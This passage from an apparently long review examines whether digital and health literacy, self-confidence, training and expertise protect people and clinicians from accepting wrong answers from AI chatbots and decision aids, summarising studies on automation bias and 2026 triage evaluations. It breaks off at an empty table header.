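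The 59% figure is an average of very different studies. Edwards and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.64, which corresponds to a share between 45% and 72%.

### AI literacy and overestimation

Researchers often use self-ratings to measure AI literacy too. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested whether people who rate their AI literacy highly are better at judging the work they do with a chatbot, in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). *Computers in Human Behavior* published the paper under a different title in 2026, but the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

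In the first study, 246 Americans attempted 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test with ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per problem. Afterwards, they guessed how many they had got right and rated their AI literacy on 31 items covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The second study repeated this, added a group without AI and promised participants extra money for accurate guesses.

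| | First study, with ChatGPT | Second study, with ChatGPT | Second study, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average guess | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Correlation of technical understanding with overestimation | 0.21 | 0.20 | Not measured |

Participants in the first study also overestimated ChatGPT. On average, they thought it would have solved nearly 18 of the 20 problems alone, though a few impossible answers above 20 inflate this figure. In the researchers' own runs, it solved 13.65. This gap is a direct measure of over-trust as defined earlier. It also suggests that participants overestimated their own scores mainly because they overestimated the tool. A current model would probably solve nearly all 20 problems, and then the same guess of 16.5 for their own scores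 could be too low.

Press coverage made the link with AI literacy sound much stronger than it was. Landymore's *AI Is Causing a Grim New Twist on the Dunning-Kruger Effect* called "AI literate" participants the "worst offenders". But the correlation between self-rated technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, which means that about 57% of people with above-median understanding overestimated themselves by more than the median. People who rated their understanding one standard deviation higher overestimated themselves by only about 0.8 of a problem more. Ratings for critical appraisal and practical application were not significantly related to overestimation in the first study.

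Low scorers overestimated themselves by more than the AI-literate did. The lowest-scoring group in the first study solved 10.8 problems and guessed it had solved 15.3, while the top group solved 16 and guessed 17.7. Across all participants, the correlation between score and overestimation was −0.43. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since the overestimate is the guess minus the score. If guesses were unrelated to scores, the correlation would be about −0.6.

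The word "literate" is also misleading, because participants rated their own understanding of AI and nobody tested it. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, accurately refers at one point to users who "considered themselves" more AI literate. But it also quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which treats the self-rating as knowledge and the correlation as a cause. The headline of Live Science's *The more that people use AI* refers to how much people use AI, but overconfidence was correlated with how they rated their understanding of it.

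In the second study, people without AI overestimated their performance by just as much as ChatGPT users did. This further weakens the popular account by Landymore, which describes a single experiment in which ChatGPT users "vastly overestimated" their performance. Only the ChatGPT group rated their AI literacy, so it is also unclear whether the link between literacy scores and overestimation has anything to do with AI. People who think highly of their technical understanding may overestimate themselves at logic problems whether or not they use AI.

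In the statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted, which allows for a general tendency to overestimate and for the ceiling of 20, people with less skill were no longer especially bad at judging themselves when they used ChatGPT. AI therefore did not make the Dunning–Kruger effect worse, as Landymore suggests it did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) accordingly interprets AI as flattening the curve.

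A less publicised result is more relevant to over-reliance. Participants rated their confidence in each answer as they went along, and in the first study they were almost as confident when they were wrong (77 out of 100 on average) as when they were right (82). In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding higher had confidence ratings that distinguished right from wrong answers somewhat less well (a correlation of −0.21). In the first study, this correlation was weaker (−0.10) and not significant.

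Self-rated understanding had almost no relation to the number of problems solved (−0.06 and −0.04). Many participants pasted in the question and took ChatGPT's answer, so their scores depended largely on its accuracy. The result is therefore not strong evidence that knowing about AI is useless.

### Why confidence may still be worth measuring

One argument for self-ratings is that confidence itself affects behaviour. People decide whether to open a chatbot, and whether to look further, partly based on what they believe they can do. A confidence questionnaire could therefore predict those decisions better than a skill test. In the acceptance studies, self-efficacy predicted perceived usefulness and ease of use more strongly than eHealth literacy did.

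Research on other tasks supports this. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating the AI's output, while those who trusted the AI more thought less critically. Koch also describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those of the 249 participants who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. So even unjustified confidence may reduce over-reliance, while increasing under-reliance.

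It matters what people are confident about, though. The knowledge workers were confident about work they knew how to do. Someone can score 40 on eHEALS without knowing what causes chest pain. If they are sure they can recognise good health information, and a chatbot's wrong answer looks good to them, their confidence may make them *more* likely to accept it. None of the studies Koch describes tested this.

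Short questionnaires also have a practical advantage. The tests by van der Vaart and colleagues and by Neter and Brainin took about an hour and a half per person, whereas a questionnaire of eight statements takes a few minutes. Most of the large surveys would not exist without short questionnaires. *Seeking But Not Discussing Online Health Information With Physicians* (2026) adds that finding, understanding, appraising and applying information are still the basic skills, whatever the source. That is a good reason to ask about those skills, but it doesn't make people's answers accurate.

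### What this means for the three views

The adoption argument is weakened least if literacy scores mostly measure confidence. The surveys would still show that people with higher eHEALS scores thought ChatGPT more useful, but the link would be with confidence instead of literacy. The argument would also become more worrying. In the earlier invented example, the more literate group acted on 24 wrong answers and the less literate group on 18. If the first group is only more confident, and no better at spotting errors, it accepts 60% of wrong answers, as the other group does, instead of 40%, and its total rises to 36.

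However, as with literacy, it is unclear whether confidence leads to use or use leads to confidence. In both Dutch samples, people who used the internet more had higher eHEALS scores (a correlation of 0.24). Among the patients, eHEALS scores also correlated with how often they looked up various kinds of health information (0.26 to 0.40).

The protective view loses most of its direct support, because Alhur and Alnasser relied on self-ratings for both literacy and the intention to verify. Studies that tested AI knowledge, such as those by Tully and colleagues, avoid this objection, but none of them measured whether people accepted wrong health advice. Self-ratings still have some value, since in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues they predicted right answers when the chatbot was wrong.

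But skill could protect people even if surveys cannot detect the effect. Suppose one standard deviation more real skill lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 0.30 standard deviations. If eHEALS scores correlate with skill at 0.34, and confidence has no effect of its own, a survey using eHEALS would find a correlation of only about −0.10 between scores and acceptance of wrong answers. If they correlate with skill at 0.18, it would find about −0.05. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but roughly 800 for 0.10 and 3,000 for 0.05.

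This also weakens one argument for the view that habit and prior trust matter more. Supporters of that view can cite studies in which self-rated literacy had no significant effect, such as Denecke and Gabarron's study of 115 people. If their health-literacy questionnaire was about as accurate as eHEALS, a sample of that size would probably have missed a real effect of skill. The evidence on trust is less vulnerable to this problem because people can report attitudes such as trust more directly than their abilities.

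A small effect of confidence could hide even more. If confidence raises acceptance of wrong answers by 0.10 standard deviations while skill lowers it by 0.30, and the correlation between the two is 0.34, the relation between confidence scores and acceptance is:

0.10 − 0.30 × 0.34 = −0.002

Skill had three times the effect of confidence, in the opposite direction, but a researcher who measured only confidence would find no relation and might conclude that literacy makes no difference.

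## Whether training and expertise prevent automation bias

If knowledge protects people from wrong advice, pilots and doctors should be good at catching a machine's mistakes. Their skill is also easier to verify than a survey respondent's, because their training and years of practice are on record. Studies of professionals can also separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the machine, which digital literacy scores tend to mix.

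### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation, but trained crews have also trusted faulty automation at sea. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments. They distinguished automation bias from complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little because other tasks compete for their attention. They found that both affected experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

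Instruction may help even if it does not fully prevent automation bias. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than the control group. Working in a crew made no difference, but in another simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

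In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, mainly of software that advises clinicians. Wrong advice raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26%, so clinicians who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases on their own would make about 25 with wrong advice. Clinicians dropped a correct judgement for the system's incorrect one at rates of 6% to 11%.

*Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to patients being given unnecessary drugs.

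A review by Goddard and colleagues found conflicting evidence on the effect of experience. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, the review found that clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions. But growing familiarity with the technology can also lead them to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. If that is right, medical experience can reduce clinicians' reliance on a tool, while experience with the tool can increase it.

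These reviews predate chatbots, but the newest ones have not settled whether training and expertise prevent automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, of which 31 raised concerns about patient safety. Only three suggested that vulnerability differs by role or experience, and in these, resident doctors and non-specialists benefited from AI but also accepted its output less critically. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians often, but not consistently, gained less from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

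### Knowing the subject

The best evidence that expertise protects against automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, the first 10 suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

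| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right, but by about 26 points when it was wrong. This fits the protective view, which predicts that knowledge makes the most difference when the AI is wrong. Yet even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong themselves.

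Expertise gave more protection in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections with primary-care physicians and medical students. Its index of automation bias is above 1 when the AI misleads clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for students and fell steadily with experience, to 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years of practice. A second index, for sticking with one's own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, fell from 1.1 to 0.68 over the same range. So the experienced clinicians seem to have been better at telling which advice to take, not simply more inclined to reject it.

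Other studies show only that experts rely less, which is not the same thing. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. One common measure of the influence of such an estimate is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

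Someone who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The pathologists' average weight was close to 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as their own first estimate, and for more under time pressure.

More experienced pathologists, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. But the AI improved accuracy overall, so they also missed some good advice. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned an accurate estimate for an inaccurate one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

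### When the doctor checks the source

A doctor can also use expertise to check the evidence behind an answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions and then saw the assistant's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

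The useful cases for measuring reliance are those in which only one party was right at the start.

| | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

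Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer that seemed to have no support, but when a source seemed to back it, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Checking sources therefore helped them reject some wrong answers but led them to accept others, much as misleading websites did in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and perceived support was not randomly assigned, so physicians who were already wavering may have been more likely to see a citation as supportive.

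The same data show why published rates of automation bias are hard to compare. In 48 cases, the physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, and they abandoned their right answer in 17 of them (35%). Those 17 cases make up only 2% of all 736 decisions. A rate over all decisions depends mostly on how often the tool is wrong, while the 35% measures how people respond when it is.

The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind current models. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but the experiment can't show whether physicians would be better at rejecting the remaining ones.

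Results also differ by profession and task. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports an experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice and mostly kept to their own judgement. The dermatologists were classifying images within their own specialty, which may have given them firmer initial opinions.

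Doctors also make the mistake of trusting AI too little. In a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). An August 2026 article in Medical Economics attributes results like this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. The article describes this tendency as strongest among highly trained experts. Experts may therefore resist wrong advice partly because they resist advice of any kind, although the ear-infection study suggests otherwise.

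### Knowing the machine

Training in AI is closer to what a digital literacy course would teach than medical experience is. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

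Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the ChatGPT recommendations.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
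|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 | |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Half of the recommendations in the second group were sound, so the averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

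The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not make physicians immune to automation bias. Every participant had received the training, so the trial could not test whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. There was also no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation but then failed to diagnose a hard case unaided would have lowered the average without showing any automation bias.

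A fuller trial would test both trained and untrained physicians under three conditions: right recommendations, wrong recommendations and none. Researchers could then measure how much training reduces the damage from wrong advice, and whether it also makes physicians reject right advice.

### Trust against self-confidence

One explanation for why expertise sometimes protects comes from experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Neville Moray, had operators run the plant with controls that they could work by hand or leave to the machine. They also rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. In the account that Lee and Moray drew from this work, people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence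 in doing the task themselves:

tendency to rely = trust in the machine − confidence in doing the task oneself

A model based on the two ratings, their changes over time and each operator's bias accounted for between 61% and 86% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Trust fell after a fault and took several trials to adjust. The operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation, which somewhat supports the view that prior trust matters. Operators also monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them.

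Confidence in this equation means confidence in doing the task oneself, not in using the AI. Experienced radiologists have more reason to trust their own reading of a mammogram, so they must trust the AI more before they defer to it. Consistent with this, the pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates adjusted them less towards the AI's. However, those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it made them feel surer.

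Now consider someone who is confident with phones and apps but not with medicine. Lee and See point out that people may trust automation and still not use it if engaging it takes too much effort. Confidence with devices should lower that effort. So a person would consult a chatbot when:

trust in the chatbot − confidence in one's own medical judgement > effort of asking

Suppose two people both rate their trust at 6 out of 10 and their medical confidence at 4, a difference of 2. Asking takes 1 point of effort for the person who is good with devices and 3 for the other, so only the first asks. But if someone read them the same wrong answer, they would be equally inclined to accept it, because the effort of asking would no longer matter. In this example, confidence with devices speeds adoption, while low medical confidence makes people more likely to defer. In the acceptance equation, b2 would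 be zero for digital skill, and any added risk would come from asking more often.

This is an inference from plant operators to patients, and it could fail in at least two ways. Skill with devices might raise trust in the chatbot itself, which would make b2 positive. Or people who are confident with devices might also become confident about medicine, and so defer less than the equation predicts.

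To test the inference, researchers would measure participants' confidence with devices separately from their confidence in their own medical judgement. Some participants would then choose whether to consult a chatbot, and others would receive its answers automatically, with right and wrong answers in random order. If the inference is correct, device confidence will predict who consults the chatbot but not who accepts its wrong answers, and people with low medical confidence will accept more of them. Researchers could also change participants' medical confidence directly, for example by randomly assigning them easy or hard practice questions. This would show whether low confidence itself causes people to defer or whether a related trait does.

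### Misjudging one's own skill

Deferring to the machine is sensible if it really is better, so it matters whether people's confidence matches their ability. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this with 732 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. An AI's estimate was available to 493 of them for half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one.

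The photographs without AI gave a measure of each person's ability, defined as the share of guesses on the correct side of 50%. They also showed how well people knew their own ability:

calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|

A score of zero is perfect. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time scores −0.15, and so does someone who is 65% confident and right 80% of the time. The score measures how well people's confidence matches their own accuracy, which is different from calibrated trust in a tool.

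Seeing the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, and helped less able people more. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more. Caplin and colleagues estimate that people who knew their ability was low gained nearly 10 points. Applying the same coefficients to people with high ability and poor calibration gives a gain of about 3 points.

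People who were less confident relative to their ability lost more when the AI was wrong, which suggests that they followed it too readily, while those who were more confident lost more when it was right. Overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. When working alone, 79.5% of people overestimated their accuracy, and the average overestimate across the whole group was 10.6 points. Even with the AI's help, 68% did worse than they would have by always copying its estimates.

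This complicates the case for building people's confidence. A more confident user may reject a wrong answer but also several right ones. Low confidence is also not a fault in someone who knows little about medicine and has a reliable tool. In this experiment, though, participants were told that the AI was better than the average person, and it outperformed about 94% of them. Chatbot users aren't told how well the chatbot performs on their symptom. Unlike medicine, guessing ages also requires no training, and no mistake was worse than any other.

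### From professionals to people at home

Even the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues called inexperienced had medical training. Most people at home have none, so if the effect of inexperience extends beyond radiologists, they should find a wrong answer even harder to resist. Digital literacy would do little to change this, because it doesn't give them an independent diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's. Health literacy might help to the extent that it lets them form their own diagnosis.

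Professionals also have more ways to check AI advice than patients do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor can examine the patient or order a blood test, while a patient can search for another source but may not be able to tell which of two conflicting sources applies. Patients do have the advantage of knowing their own symptoms and history, so they may notice when an answer doesn't fit.

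Doctors have duties to their patients and can face consequences for a mistake. In the flight simulations, responsibility for performance reduced automation bias, but nobody holds people at home responsible for checking a chatbot's advice. Because their own health is at stake, they might be at least as careful, or frightened enough to accept the first reassuring answer. The simulations didn't test the effect of personal danger, so their results don't show which is more likely.

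Doctors get feedback from test results and returning patients, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* finds that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Patients get less feedback, since they see far fewer cases and often never learn what was wrong with them. Someone who has had months of good answers from a chatbot is in a similar position to the radiologists after the AI's first 10 correct suggestions, and may have developed learned dependency.

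Complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, and the pathologists relied on the AI more when they were short of time. These pressures are less common at home, where someone with a rash can usually reread the answer and wait a day before acting on it. But someone with chest pain has to decide quickly, and a wrong answer does the most harm in such cases.

Finally, the suggestions in these experiments were wrong far more often than a good tool's would be. The radiologists saw 12 errors in 40 suggestions, and some of the physicians in Pakistan saw three in six. Fewer errors would mean fewer bad decisions overall, but users would also have less practice in spotting errors and less reason to look for them. People at home could therefore accept a larger share of wrong answers than participants did in these trials.

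## Whether lay users can judge a medical answer, and how much trust chatbots deserve

People without medical training were choosing health tools long before chatbots, and app stores publish their ratings of health apps. If those ratings tend to agree with experts' assessments, lay users can recognise quality to some degree.

### Stars and quality in health apps

Experts often assess apps with the Mobile App Rating Scale, which scores engagement, functionality, appearance and information quality from 1 to 5. In *Quality Assessment of Smartphone Medication Management Apps in France*, users' star ratings correlated with experts' scores at 0.55 on Google's store and 0.46 on Apple's, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Users gave the apps more than 4 stars on average, while the expert reviewers' own star ratings averaged just under 3.

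Results differ for other kinds of app. *Evaluation of Mobile Intermittent Fasting Applications in Chinese App Stores* reports no significant correlation between users' ratings and quality scores. But in *Features, Design, and Adherence to Evidence-Based Behavioral Parenting Principles*, parenting apps with more than three stars scored 3.85 for information, compared with 3.46 for those with low ratings or none. Some apps in the second group may simply have been new or obscure.

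Star ratings may reflect the experience of using an app more than the quality of its advice. In *Mobile Phone Apps for Food Allergies or Intolerances in App Stores*, they correlated significantly with experts' scores for engagement (0.69) but not with their scores for information (0.42). The p-values imply a sample of about 14 apps, too few to show that the two correlations differ. The pattern is plausible, though, since most users can tell that an app is dull or keeps crashing, but not that it has left out an allergen.

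Of the 107 people surveyed in *Stakeholders' views and opinions on existing guidelines*, 66% looked at store ratings and reviews when choosing a mental health app. When asked what mattered in an app, 83% named functionality, 77% ease of use and 57% research evidence. In *Discovery of and Interest in Health Apps*, focus-group participants did not find research evidence very compelling, and people often assumed that an app was credible if a trusted source had helped to develop it. *Factors Related to User Ratings and User Downloads of Mobile Apps* reports that cheaper and better-rated apps for maternal and infant health had more downloads.

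Self-rated eHealth literacy seems to make little difference to people's choices about health apps. Lupiáñez-Villanueva, Folkvord and Vanden Abeele (2020), in *Influence of the Business Revenue, Recommendation, and Provider Models*, described a hypothetical health app to 2,016 people in Spain, Germany and the Netherlands. People were more inclined to download it if it complied with European data-protection law, if they liked to seek out health information, and usually if doctors recommended it instead of a patients' association. Once the analysis controlled for interest in health information, eHealth literacy rarely predicted the intention to download, and in Germany more literate people were often willing to pay less. This is weak evidence against the argument that literacy leads to adoption, although literacy may do so partly by making people more interested in health information.

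A chatbot's answer has no stars or reviews. The user has only the text to go on, and perhaps some links.

### Judging an answer by reading it

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well lay people judge medical answers written by AI. The study appeared in NEJM AI in 2025, but it used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model far weaker than current chatbots. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' answers from the telemedicine site HealthTap, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Based on accuracy ratings from four physicians, 56% of GPT-3's answers fell in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

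The study had 300 participants, 100 in each of three experiments, and each participant read ten questions, each with one answer. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, the rate expected by chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers and judged their quality.

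| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, they accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers, only 8 percentage points less than for the high-accuracy ones. That gap is b1 in the acceptance equation if we treat all readers as one group.

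However, an answer in the "low accuracy" group was not necessarily wrong. The physicians rated each answer as accurate with a "yes", "maybe" or "no", and three "maybe" votes were enough to put it in the low group. They also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect a bias against AI, in which case the 87% overstates how gullible lay readers were.

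Lay readers did much better than this in the study by Denecke and Gabarron. How well people can tell good answers from bad ones probably depends on how obvious the errors are, so neither result shows how often the public catches mistakes in general.

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in accurate AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate ones. This suggests that readers did not simply defer to the label, which should have raised trust in both.

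The main analysis doesn't compare more literate readers with less literate ones. But the participants were mostly between 18 and 49 and used an online research platform, so inexperience with digital tools is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

### What goes wrong in conversation

Reading a finished answer is only part of the task, because chatbot users also have to describe their problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (Nature Medicine, February 2026), reports a randomised trial of the whole exchange. The headache example at the start comes from this trial.

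Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

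| | Models alone, on average | Participants using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used their normal sources, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's, chose the right action about as often as chatbot users did. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

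The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, much less often than when they had the full scenario. Users also omitted details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in just seven of those. In the headache example, both users described terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one sent to hospital said that the pain had come on suddenly.

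Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The chatbots proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Some participants must have thought of conditions themselves, but if every condition they listed came from the chatbot, they kept about 69% of its correct suggestions and 56% of its incorrect ones. This 13-point gap is not far from the 8-point gap in the second experiment by Shekar and colleagues.

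The gap between the models and their users may be smaller than the table suggests. A response counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be correct than a participant who listed one. The models also did poorly at choosing an action, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place for care.

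The chatbots made some conversational mistakes that were unrelated to missing symptoms. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants coped well. One seems to have withheld a detail on purpose, then used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others redirected the conversation after a mistake. But one participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

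Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with language models. They used the answers to check for confounding, but didn't compare skilled users with others in their main results. The participants did paid tasks on a website, so most could presumably use a chat window without help. They struggled to know what to tell the chatbot and which of its suggestions to believe, which depends more on medical knowledge than on digital skill.

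The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its scores for the models are out of date. Its findings about users may also be out of date, because users could do better with a chatbot that asks about missing symptoms, even if they know no more about medicine.

### How accurate chatbots are in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to a limited number of users in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the product's first independent safety test, published in February. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in 51.6% of responses to emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) also cites a 64.8% rate of excessive urgency for cases suited to home care. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that the test used single prompts, whereas the product is meant for conversations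 in which patients can answer follow-up questions.

The 51.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, trace it to 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered 16 variants of each of four cases. Two of the cases were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a clinician who audited the retest doubted that the asthma cases required an emergency department.

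In the retest, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of all 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original prompts resembled an exam, with instructions to choose one of four letters and not ask questions. The researchers varied the wording and the answer format.

| Prompt and answer | Advice within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergencies |
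|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, choice of letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, choice of letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the same 60 cases in the original study's data, so it did about as well as general-purpose models.

The measured rate of missed emergencies tripled when the models answered in their own words, but in every one of those "misses" the model advised seeing a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised measuring glucose and ketones, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scoring counted this as advice to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who followed the advice carefully would probably be safe, but one who read only the first line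 might not be.

Requiring multiple-choice answers can also make a model look worse. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department for an asthma attack in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered freely. The retest shows how much a score depends on the test, but each format produced new answers, so it can't separate changes in the advice from changes in how the researchers scored it.

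Clinicians don't score 100% on such questions either. They averaged about 83% and 85% on two sets of patients' questions in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). Those cases differ from the ones in the retest, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a score near 80% partly reflects disagreement about the right advice.

Current chatbots have a clearer weakness when the patient hasn't said enough. Hua and colleagues built 500 cases from medical conversations and revealed each patient's information in up to three stages. At each stage, a model could ask for more information or recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 of these stages, first with the patient's words alone and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

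| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
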